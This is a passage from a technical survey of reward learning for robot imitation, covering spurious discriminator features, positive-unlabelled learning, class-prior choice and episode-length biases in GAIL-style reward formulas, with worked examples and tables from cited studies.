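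With one training algorithm, the penalty raised GAIL's average score for a simulated four-legged robot from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. On a simple navigation task, at least one penalty strength improved the score in seven of the eight set-ups, and at least one made it worse in seven of the eight. The penalty cannot help if the spurious feature is the same in every setting, for example if all the experts used the same light-coloured gripper.

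### When the policy's successes count as failures

The pull towards spurious features that Xu and Denil describe grows as the policy improves. Suppose the discriminator can use only whether a run succeeded. Every expert run succeeds, and the policy succeeds in a fraction q of its runs. From the formula for the optimal D, a success scores 1/(1 + q) and a failure scores 0. The loss that remains is

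| Policy's success rate | D for a success | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.39 |

A success still scores above a failure at every stage, so in this idealised case the wrong labels shrink the reward for succeeding without changing its sign. The main danger is in the last column, because only differences unrelated to success can reduce the remaining loss, and using them reduces it more as the policy improves. If one such difference separates the data perfectly, the loss falls to 0 and the policy's successes score 0, just like its failures.

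Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage from false negatives, which are successful rollouts that carry a negative training label. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". As a diagnostic, they used the simulator's true reward to remove these rollouts from the discriminator's negative examples, but did not give that reward to the policy.

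This test requires the true outcome, which is usually unavailable. A practical remedy is to give each of the policy's rollouts a different, randomly chosen instruction before using it as a negative example. A rollout that puts the green ball next to the red key succeeds under its own instruction but almost certainly fails under "go to the yellow box". A second classifier learns to distinguish complete demonstrations from ones cut short, and the policy's reward is the average of the two classifiers' rewards.

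The table gives success rates for the smallest sets of demonstrations, which contained about 2,000 to 5,500 runs depending on the task. This was 1/64 of the number behavioural cloning needed to succeed more than 99% of the time.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
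| GAIL with successes removed from the negatives | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Changed instructions and second classifier | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

The third row is the strongest evidence, because it differs from ordinary GAIL only in the choice of negatives. GAIL reached 95–99% with the full sets of demonstrations, so removing the wrong labels mainly reduces how many demonstrations are needed.

The remedy can introduce its own spurious feature. If the changed instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room, the discriminator can identify the negative from the first image. Żołna and colleagues added the second classifier partly to counter this. They also tried changing the instructions of expert runs only, so that the discriminator was never trained on the policy's behaviour. On the hardest task with all the demonstrations, this version succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 94.9%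 for ordinary GAIL. The policy had apparently exploited the discriminator. Adding the second classifier raised the rate to 99.6%.

Changing the instructions also requires a task with several possible goals. If the task has only one goal, one can either add other goals to the training or use positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the policy's rollouts as a mixture of successes and failures.

### How RoboReward makes its failures

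Newer reward models often have to judge many tasks and robots, but most of the available recordings show successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) sampled demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and gave each the top score of 5. It added runs from RoboArena, in which people had graded both successes and natural failures, and then altered the successful runs in two ways.

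The first alteration keeps the video and changes the command. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" would count as partly done and "clean the pot on the stove" as not done. One language model describes the video and plans commands that should score from 1 to 4, a second writes them, and the first checks them against fixed scoring rules. The second alteration keeps the command and cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point. This gave 45,072 training examples in total, including some that fail in only one minor respect.

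Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 other examples whose scores a person had verified. They measured each model's error as its average distance from the correct score. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error, 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691. GPT-5 had an error of 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, had 0.906. The comparison covers models up to December 2025. GPT-5 mini had also helped to create and check the examples, which may have favoured it.

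To see what the altered examples contributed, the researchers retrained the smaller RoboReward model without them:

| Training data | Error on all test examples | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any altered examples | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs the wider range of failures that altered examples provide. But the improvement comes entirely from test failures that the same procedure created. The altered examples made almost no difference on RoboArena's natural failures. The training data already included other RoboArena runs, so this doesn't show whether altered examples help with natural failures on an unfamiliar robot.

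Training a real robot arm gives better evidence because the reward model had to evaluate the policy's own failures. Before training, the policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. Training with RoboReward as the reward raised these rates to 50% and 80%, compared with 10% and 45% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 75% and 90% for a person's judgements. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but RoboReward's improvement over the starting policy is large.

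Lee and colleagues show failed runs that received full marks from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one, the gripper missed the handle and ended up beside it with the drawer still closed, and the model gave 5 out of 5. When they asked it to describe the video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. In another, the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel, and the model again gave a 5. It gave only a 2 to a run that did open the drawer.

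In tests by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward was good at filtering finished runs but the worst at detecting when a robot lost progress it had made. This may be partly because neither of its alterations creates an example of lost progress.

### Questions to ask of a training set

- Can anything except the task separate the two classes? One test is to train a separate classifier on the first frames alone. If it can tell positives from negatives in new episodes, the recordings differ before the robot has done anything. Speed, episode length and camera position deserve the same test.
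- Do new demonstrations score as high as the ones used for training? In the block-lifting case, 25 were enough to expose the memorising.
- Which failures look most like success, and are they among the negatives? For the book, these might include holding it at the shelf, shelving the wrong book, or placing the right one so that it falls off again.
- If the negatives are altered successes, does the alteration leave a trace? An instruction that mentions a missing object does, and so may a video that always stops in mid-movement.
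- How many negatives are really successes? For a discriminator, the answer changes as the policy improves, so somebody has to keep checking a sample of recent rollouts by hand.

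## Treating the policy's behaviour as unlabelled data

Once a policy starts to succeed, some of a discriminator's negative examples have the wrong label. Xu and Denil avoid this by treating the policy's rollouts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, while the demonstrations are still labelled as successes. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about image generators in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, since a generator's output may eventually look as realistic as the real images.

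Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier on data in which some examples are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled. Medical records, for example, may confirm that some people have a disease without confirming that everybody else is free of it. The method predates its use for rewards. It also requires the class prior η, which here is the share of successes among the unlabelled rollouts.

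### Measuring errors on failures without labelled failures

If every rollout had a correct label, we would train the classifier to minimise

η R¹(successes) + (1 − η) R⁰(failures)

R¹ is the average loss on a set of examples if the right answer for all of them is "success", and R⁰ is the average loss if the right answer is "failure". The demonstrations give an estimate of the first term. The second term seems to need labelled failures, but we can get it from the rollouts. Suppose we treat every rollout as a failure, including the successful ones. The average loss is then

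R⁰(rollouts) = η R⁰(successes) + (1 − η) R⁰(failures)

If the demonstrations resemble the policy's successes, R⁰(demonstrations) can stand in for R⁰(successes). Rearranging gives

(1 − η) R⁰(failures) = R⁰(rollouts) − η R⁰(demonstrations)

The right-hand side contains no labelled failures. Substituting it into the first formula gives the PU loss:

η R¹(demonstrations) + R⁰(rollouts) − η R⁰(demonstrations)

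As an example, suppose that 40 of 100 rollouts succeed, so η = 0.4. The classifier accepts all the demonstrations, all 40 successes and 6 of the 60 failures. If each wrong answer costs 1, R⁰ is simply the fraction of a set that the classifier accepts. This is 0.46 for the rollouts and 1 for the demonstrations, so

0.46 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.06

Dividing by the share of failures, 0.6, gives a false-positive rate of 10%, which is correct. However, the result depends heavily on η:

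| Assumed η | 0.46 − η | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 32.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | negative, so clipped to 0 |

With η = 0.2, only 20 of the 46 accepted rollouts can be successes, so the other 26 count as errors among the 80 supposed failures. With η = 0.5, there should be 50 successes, but the classifier accepted only 46 rollouts.

The same formula shows what the classifier learns. With the logarithmic loss that GAIL uses, a state contributes

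−η p_expert log D − (p_policy − η p_expert) log(1 − D)

to the PU loss, and the value of D that minimises this is

D = η p_expert / p_policy

If η is right and the demonstrations resemble the policy's successes, this is the probability that the state comes from a success. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the general result that, with exact averages and a flexible enough classifier, PU learning has the same optimum as training with full labels.

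If an idealised discriminator can use only whether a run succeeded, GAIL's score for a success falls as the policy improves. With the correct η, the PU score stays at 1 and the remaining loss stays at 0, so also using a spurious feature would not lower the loss.

### Why the estimate needs clipping

The PU estimate of the average loss on failures can be negative, even though the true average cannot. This can happen when η is set too high, as in the table, when small samples differ by chance, or when a neural network memorises the demonstrations.

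The loss for treating a demonstration as a failure is −log(1 − D), which grows without limit as D approaches 1. The PU loss subtracts this term, so the network can keep lowering its total loss by becoming ever more certain about the demonstrations. Suppose D is 0.99 on the demonstrations and 0.1 on every rollout. With η = 0.4, the estimate for the failures is

0.105 − 0.4 × 4.605 = −1.74

Raising D to 0.999 on the demonstrations lowers it further, to −2.66, without any improvement on the rollouts.

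In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), Kiryo, Niu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a large network to separate images of even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. The training loss kept falling and became negative, while the loss on new images did not improve. By the end, the network did worse on new images than one trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones.

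Their solution is the non-negative estimator, which limits the part that should never be negative:

η R¹(demonstrations) + max(0, R⁰(rollouts) − η R⁰(demonstrations))

With this change, the PU network had the lowest loss of the three on new images. Clipping makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks quickly with more data as long as the true loss on failures is above zero.

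Xu and Denil replace the 0 with −β, where β is a small tolerance for random variation between batches of training data, though they set β to 0 in most of their experiments. If the estimate falls below −β, the next update raises it by lowering the classifier's scores on demonstrations and raising them on rollouts, which undoes some of the memorising.

Clipping also matters when a spurious feature separates the two sources of data. A classifier could use such a feature to accept every demonstration and reject every rollout, which is the best possible result under GAIL's loss. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1, the PU estimate is 0 − η, which is negative for any η above zero, so the updates push the classifier away from this solution. A classifier that accepts all the demonstrations must also accept at least a share η of the rollouts to keep the estimate from going negative. As Xu and Denil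 point out in their 2019 preprint, the loss does not determine which rollouts these are. That depends on how the network generalises, so the classifier could still accept the wrong ones.

Anyone implementing the method should start from the general formula, because the GAIL loss written out in the preprint appears to swap the expert and policy averages in the clipped part. The conference version puts them in the right places. With D high for the expert, the classifier maximises

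E_expert[log D] + min(β/η, (1/η) E_policy[log(1 − D)] − E_expert[log(1 − D)])

This is the clipped loss divided by η, with its sign reversed.

### When demonstrations and successes differ

The derivation assumes that the demonstrations are a fair sample of all successes. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) calls this the "selected completely at random" assumption, which means that whether a positive example has a label must not depend on its features. Demonstrations can easily violate it, for example if the expert always lifts an object by its middle while the policy learns to lift it by one end.

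Suppose the classifier in the earlier example still accepts all the demonstrations and the same 6 policy failures, but only 35 of the policy's 40 successes. The estimate becomes 0.41 − 0.40 = 0.01, because the 5 rejected successes cancel out 5 of the 6 false positives. This gives a false-positive rate of 1.7%, when the true rate is still 10%.

Training has the same weakness. If the policy succeeds in a way that no demonstration shows, p_expert is zero, and so is the optimal D. D is only slightly higher for the policy that finishes faster than the expert. That policy's share of visits to the finished state is three times the expert's, so D can be at most 0.33 there, even with η = 1. PU learning therefore corrects the labels only of successes that look like the demonstrations.

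Poor demonstrations cause a different problem, because some of the supposed positives are not successes. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, mixed good and poor demonstrations of three simulated walking and running tasks. GAIL with rollouts treated as unlabelled did about as well as ordinary GAIL, and sometimes worse, because it was still trained to imitate every demonstration.

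Wang and colleagues reversed the roles by treating the demonstrations as unlabelled and the policy's rollouts as the known class. Early in training, the policy behaves more like the poor demonstrations, so the discriminator learns to give those demonstrations low scores and the policy moves towards the good ones. Their method beat the corresponding standard method in all 12 comparisons. According to their analysis, however, the policy gradually learns to imitate the remaining demonstrations too, so the method protects best against poor demonstrations early in training.

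### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested PU rewards on three simulated tasks. A two-legged figure had to walk, and a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red block on a blue one. The classifiers received only camera images, while the policies also received positions and other measurements. Policies trained on the true reward produced the demonstrations, 50 each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking.

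All the imitation methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, GAIL learned something useful only with random changes to the images, and even then clipped PU learning was faster and reached a higher peak, close to the expert. At stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU version reached a much higher peak but fell short of the expert. Its performance eventually levelled off and declined in both lifting and stacking.

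To see why GAIL did worse at lifting, the researchers tracked how often its discriminator and the PU classifier accepted images from several sources. Both rejected almost all images from a fixed set of failures. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new ones, which shows that it was memorising. The PU classifier accepted 100% of both the training demonstrations and the new ones.

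The share of rollouts that the PU classifier accepted also rose as the policy improved, ending near the chosen η of 0.5. Xu and Denil present this as a correct estimate of the share of successes. I find this less convincing, because the clipped loss pushes the accepted share towards η whether or not η is correct. The new demonstrations and known failures are better evidence, since their true class doesn't depend on η.

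In another lifting test, the other objects on the table were cubes in the demonstrations but longer blocks during the policy's training. A discriminator could use this difference, which a person might barely notice, to identify the source of every image. The PU version still did better than GAIL. The difference in objects breaks the assumption that demonstrations look like the policy's successes, so the benefit probably comes from clipping, which penalises a perfect separation of the two sources.

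These comparisons used five runs per method. The results for lifting and stacking are good evidence that PU learning can delay overfitting in a discriminator, but the conditions were favourable because the demonstrations came from trained policies and had none of the differences in style that a human operator would introduce.

### Switching off an unreliable reward

PU learning can also protect a reward model that predicts a number for each state instead of a class. Xu and Denil trained such a model on recordings that included the true rewards. The recordings came from policies at different stages of training, from random movement to expert performance. The model could still be badly wrong in states unlike any in these recordings.

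They therefore trained a second classifier to recognise where the reward model was reliable. Its positive examples were the states with known rewards, where anyone can check the model's predictions. The policy's own states were unlabelled, since some resembled the recordings and others did not. Here, η is the share of the policy's states in which the reward model is reliable, which need not equal its success rate. The policy received

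- the predicted reward if D was above 0.5
- zero otherwise.

This rule assumes that predicted rewards are never negative. If they could be, a policy might escape a penalty by moving to an unfamiliar state.

Without the classifier, the policies found a different exploit in each task:

| Task | What the policy did | What the PU classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Posed as if walking but stayed still | Cut the reward to zero once the figure stopped |
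| Lifting | Dropped the object with the gripper out of the camera's view | Suppressed the reward as soon as the gripper left the view |
| Stacking | Blocked the cameras' view of all the objects | Detected the unfamiliar view early in the exploit |

A common alternative is to train several reward models and use the lowest prediction, in the hope that they will not all overestimate the same state. The ensemble did better than a single model at first on the walking task, but its policy soon deteriorated. Xu and Denil attribute this to all the models making unreliable predictions in the new states, since taking the minimum cannot help if every prediction is too high.

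In the lifting task, the ensemble did no better than a single model, while the policy with the clipped PU classifier did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In the stacking task, the PU version again reached the best possible performance. A classifier that treated all the policy's states as unreliable improved the policy at first, but the policy later got worse because the classifier had overfitted to the recordings and was suppressing correct rewards. When the researchers changed the shape of the other objects in the lifting task, the PU version remained close to optimal.

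However, the classifier detects unfamiliar states and does not check the predicted reward. If the reward model is wrong in a state that looks like the recordings, the classifier will not catch the error. It may also suppress the reward for a good solution that none of the recorded policies tried. Xu and Denil's recordings ranged from random movement to expert performance, which made both problems less likely. Recordings of experts alone would cover much less of what a policy does early in training.

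### Choosing η as the policy improves

The true η should rise during training, but Xu and Denil kept their value fixed. Suppose the fixed value is 0.4 and the classifier still accepts every success and 10% of failures. If the policy's success rate rises to 80%, the classifier accepts 82% of rollouts. The estimated false-positive rate is then (0.82 − 0.40)/0.60 = 70%, seven times the true rate. Training then lowers the scores of rollouts even though most are now successes, which is the original problem with GAIL.

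Early in training, the error is in the opposite direction. When the policy succeeds 5% of the time, the classifier accepts 14.5% of rollouts and the estimate is 0.145 − 0.40 = −0.255. Clipping then pushes the classifier to accept more rollouts, even though 95% of them are failures. A fixed η can therefore create false positives for a weak policy and false negatives for a strong one. Training usually samples from a store of old and new rollouts, so the true η in that store changes more slowly than the policy's current success rate.

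This could explain why the PU policies eventually got worse in the two arm tasks. Xu and Denil also suspect the constantly changing data, but they did not test a changing η. In the lifting task, a low fixed η made the classifier reject everything, including new demonstrations, and a high η made it accept everything, including known failures. The best policy came from η = 0.5.

η was chosen separately for each task by trying several values. The imitation experiments used 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Stacking, the hardest task, probably did not have the largest share of successes, so η seems to have worked partly as a setting for the classifier's leniency. This kind of search also requires a way to tell which policy is best. The simulator's true reward can do that, but a learned reward is most useful where no true reward is available.

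Later work has often treated η as a setting too. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a large comparison of design choices, varies both η and β. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), Żołna, Novikov and colleagues used η = 0.5 for every task. Their method, ORIL, learns a reward and a policy from stored recordings without running the policy during training, so the true η stays constant. They report that about 25% of the recorded arm episodes were successful. But they also say they turned about one in sixteen successes into demonstrations, and their demonstration counts would then imply success rates of 32% to 60%. It is therefore unclear how far 0.5 was from the true η.

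ORIL's ordinary PU loss, without clipping, still helped in the two arm tasks below. The table shows average total rewards over three runs:

| Reward used | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with PU learning | 214 | 257 |
| Learned, with TRAIL's constraint | 224 | 178 |
| Learned, with neither | 173 | 232 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

PU learning was the best choice overall, though TRAIL's constraint did slightly better at sliding. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also found that performance dropped significantly in some settings without PU learning. The choice of PU technique mattered less than the method's other differences from ORIL. These results support using PU learning with stored data even when η is only roughly right, but they don't test an η that changes with the policy.

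In their preprint, Xu and Denil suggest raising η on a schedule or estimating it repeatedly during training. One way to estimate it is to find the largest share of the rollouts that the demonstrations could account for. According to *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), simple versions of this method overestimate η when the two classes overlap. If 40 of 100 rollouts succeed and 10 others are near misses that look almost the same, the estimate may be close to 0.5. The classifier would then learn to accept the near misses too, and these are the failures a policy is most likely to exploit. The same paper describes a correction by du Plessis and colleagues that removes this overestimate in ordinary classification. Researchers are still studying how to estimate a class prior that shifts, as in *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled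 data* (2025).

Setting η too high is riskier when a policy is in training than when the data are fixed, because the classifier can accept failures and the policy can then learn to produce more of them. Kiryo and colleagues used fixed data to test values of η between 80% and 120% of the true one. Low values did more harm than high ones, and on one image dataset the highest value worked best.

A person can also estimate η by checking a random sample of recent rollouts. If 20 of 50 are successes, the estimate is 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.07. In the example with 46 accepted rollouts, moving η one standard error down to 0.33 gives a false-positive rate of 19%, while moving it up to 0.47 gives a negative rate, which is impossible. Fifty labels are therefore enough to notice that η is badly out of date, but too few for a precise error estimate. The preprint also derives a loss that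 combines demonstrations and unlabelled rollouts with known failures, so the failures found this way can be used for training.

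## Turning the classifier's score into a reward

The training code converts D, a probability, into a reward for each step and adds up those rewards over an episode, which ends when the agent finishes the task, fails or runs out of time. The total depends on the number of steps as well as on how expert-like each step is. A policy can therefore learn the wrong behaviour even if the labels are correct and the classifier makes no mistakes, because the reward formula favours long or short episodes.

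Three reward formulas are common. GAIL uses −log(1 − D). According to Kostrikov and colleagues, researchers often use log D for tasks with a penalty at every step. The third, log D − log(1 − D), comes from Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). When D is optimal, this reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of expert to policy visits.

| Formula | Range | D = 0.3 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.7 |
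|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0 to ∞ | 0.357 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| log D | −∞ to 0 | −1.204 | −0.693 | −0.357 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −∞ to ∞ | −0.847 | 0 | 0.847 |

All three rise with D, so they agree on which of two steps is more expert-like. They disagree about when to stop. Suppose D is 0.5 at every step, as it is after perfect imitation, and the discount is 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. If each step earns r, an episode of T steps earns r × (1 − 0.99^T)/0.01 in total:

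| Formula | End after 5 steps | Finish in 20 steps | Loop for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3.4 | 12.6 | 69.3 |
| log D | −3.4 | −12.6 | −69.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first formula, a robot that could shelve its book in 20 steps earns more than five times as much reward by never shelving it. With the second, it loses less reward by dropping the book after 5 steps than by finishing the task, if the drop ends the episode. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias. The third formula avoids both biases only when D is exactly 0.5. At D = 0.3, ending after 5 steps gives a return of −4.2, while finishing in 20 gives −15.4. At D = 0.7, looping forever gives 84.7.

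These totals count the reward after the episode ends as zero, as most training code does. Zero is the lowest possible reward under −log(1 − D) and the highest under log D. Under −log(1 − D), ending the episode is therefore as bad as behaving in the least expert-like way forever.

A frozen success classifier has the same problem if the policy receives its score D as the reward at every step. A robot that holds a nearly finished state at D = 0.4 forever earns 40. If it finishes at step 20 and the episode ends there, it earns only 7.8, even with D = 1 at the last step.

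### An optimal discriminator that rewards a detour

D was constant in these examples, but Kostrikov and colleagues show that the bias remains when the discriminator is optimal. Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, and to state 2 again before going to the goal.

Moving from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the policy's, so D is 0.5. Moving to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions and a quarter of the policy's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D is 0 there. With −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms.) The totals at a discount of 0.99 are

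direct route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44

The discriminator correctly gives the backward move the lowest possible score, but the policy still gets more total reward by taking the detour because it can then repeat the forward move and be rewarded for it again.

Refitting the discriminator is unlikely to solve this. If the policy looped between the two states forever, it would earn 0.693 on every other step, or 34.8 in total. The move to the goal would then appear only in the demonstrations, so refitting would raise its D. But D would have to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1 for the direct route to earn more than the loop.

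### Learning a reward for the state after the end

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, removes the assumption that ending an episode is worth zero. It ends every demonstration and rollout with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. In this state, an extra input to the discriminator is 1 and all the other inputs are 0. The extra input is 0 in every other state. The discriminator learns a score for the absorbing state as it does for any other, and the policy keeps earning the corresponding reward forever.

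If D is 0.5 everywhere, including the absorbing state, the reward per step is the same before and after the episode ends. Every episode then earns 69.3 with the first formula, −69.3 with the second and 0 with the third, whatever its length.

The preference for a particular length now has to come from the demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration has 20 steps plus one example of the absorbing state, so the absorbing state makes up 1 in 21 of the expert's examples. If the policy ends its episodes after 5 steps, the absorbing state makes up 1 in 6 of its examples, and the optimal D there is 0.22. With log D as the reward, each step in the absorbing state gives −1.50. If D is still 0.5 at the ordinary steps, the total reward is −146 for ending after 5 steps and −136 for ending after 20, so training favours longer episodes. If the policy instead never ended its episodes, the absorbing state would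 appear only in the demonstrations, so its D would rise towards 1 and training would favour ending episodes.

DAC adds the absorbing state only when an episode really ends. A time limit that cuts off a continuing task does not produce a terminal state, according to *Handling Time Limits* in the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks. Treating the cut-off as an ending would train the discriminator as if the expert had chosen to stop.

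Kostrikov and colleagues first measured how much a policy can gain from the bias alone. They replaced the discriminator with a constant D of 0.5 and trained a policy on −log(1 − D) in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward without falling. Without using any demonstrations, the policy reached a true reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning. Since a fall ends the episode, a constant positive reward is enough to teach the robot to stay upright.

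They also tested two tasks where speed matters. A simulated arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible, or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations, a policy trained on −log(1 − D) without the absorbing state failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the expert. But the algorithm in the paper's appendix uses log D − log(1 − D), so this comparison may have changed the formula as well as how episode endings were handled.

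The absorbing state's total reward can be calculated directly as 99 times its reward per step, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much less stable when they did this. So they had the training algorithm estimate the total from repeated steps instead.

### Tasks with good and bad endings

Jena and colleagues object that DAC uses the same absorbing state for every ending. If opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one is correct, all four lead to the same state, which gives the same reward forever. Only the last few steps distinguish a success from a failure, and at a discount of 0.99 their rewards can be small compared with the discounted total from the absorbing state.

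They propose a neutral reward function, meaning one that can be positive or negative, and use log D − log(1 − D). Their argument starts with an ideal discriminator that pays R for an expert action and 0 for any other. Just before the goal, the agent can finish and earn R, or alternate between wrong and right actions and earn

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

where γ is the discount. Looping earns at least as much as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or more, and at γ = 0.99 it earns about 50 times as much. If a wrong action costs R instead of earning 0, the loop earns −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better. Ending early with a wrong action is also worse than completing the expert's route.

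The argument assumes that the agent already takes expert actions most of the time. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained policy is easy to distinguish from the expert, so the third formula gives it mostly negative rewards early in training. The first thing the policy learns may then be to end the episode.

The experiments used five tasks in a simulated grid. In the first two, only reaching the goal ends the episode, while the other three also have bad endings. The success rates cover 20 runs from each of three trained policies:

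| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Goal beside lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The third row is the clearest evidence of termination bias. Policies trained with a constant penalty, which contains no information from the expert, solved the empty room every time and reached the goal beside the lava in 65% of runs. The first row shows survival bias just as clearly, because the episodes always ran until the time limit.

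The evidence against DAC is weaker. Jena and colleagues tested their own version, which learns only from the current policy's rollouts, whereas the original also reuses old ones. Their version also fell short on the locked door task, which has only one ending, so multiple endings cannot explain all of its failures. Their explanation closely fits only the four-door task, where their version did about as well as a policy that picks a door at random. The differences between log D and the neutral formula are also uncertain because there were only three trained policies per method.

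### Disagreement over the best formula

A year later, Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Wang compared eight formulas on six simulated movement tasks, with five demonstrations per task. The table gives normalised true rewards for five of the formulas, where a score near 0 is a failure and a score near 1 is a success:

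| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) | D | e^D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.11 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.24 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Wang's results fit the account of Kostrikov and colleagues, although Wang presents them as conflicting with it. In the first four tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls or gets into a bad position, so surviving is most of the task and survival bias helps. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, the policy cannot end the episode early, and all eight formulas did about equally well. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people think and that the bias towards ending early is more common, but the choice of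 tasks is a simpler explanation.

The sign of the reward does not fully explain how well a formula performs. The formula e^D is always positive but did badly on Ant and Walker2d. Wang suspects that it gives too much reward for behaviour unlike the expert's, since the reward is 1 even when D = 0. The neutral formula's performance also depends on the training algorithm. On BipedalWalker, it did poorly with PPO, which learns from recent rollouts, but very well with TD3, which reuses old ones.

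*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* reports a much larger comparison, with more than 500,000 agents trained on ten tasks under many combinations of settings, including different reward formulas with and without an absorbing state. In five of these tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones usually mean better behaviour. On those five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when there was no absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared when one was added. This is the strongest evidence that −log(1 − D) appears to work well on such tasks largely because of its bias.

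Once the absorbing state was in place, the best formula depended on who gave the demonstrations. With demonstrations from trained policies, the neutral formula did best in every task, and log D was only slightly worse. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) did best. The researchers suspect this is because it limits the penalty for behaviour the expert never shows, whereas the neutral formula doesn't. A policy may be unable to match a human exactly, for example because the human pauses to think. Only two tasks had human demonstrations, and in both the human could decide when to stop while the policy always ran for 200 steps, so this result may not carry over to other tasks.

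Chirra and colleagues searched for a better formula automatically. A language model proposed 200 candidates by combining and changing existing formulas, and the researchers trained a policy with each one on a simplified version of the game *Space Invaders*. The winner was

0.5 × D × (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is log D − log(1 − D) and tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1. In the game used for the search, it improved the normalised score by 12.5% over GAIL's formula. It also did significantly better than the older formulas on two other simplified games, where AIRL's formula and log D did poorly. Chirra and colleagues think that those two gave mostly negative rewards and so encouraged the agent to end its games early.

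The new formula's reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it still has survival bias. At D = 0.5 it gives 0.25 per step, which totals 4.6 over 20 steps and 25 for looping for ever. But it gives very little reward for behaviour that is clearly unlike the expert's. At D = 0.12 it gives 0.002 per step, compared with 0.128 for −log(1 − D), so the reward for aimless survival is about a sixtieth as large. The search also scored formulas on a game where staying alive helps, so it did not favour formulas without survival bias.

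### How current work handles endings

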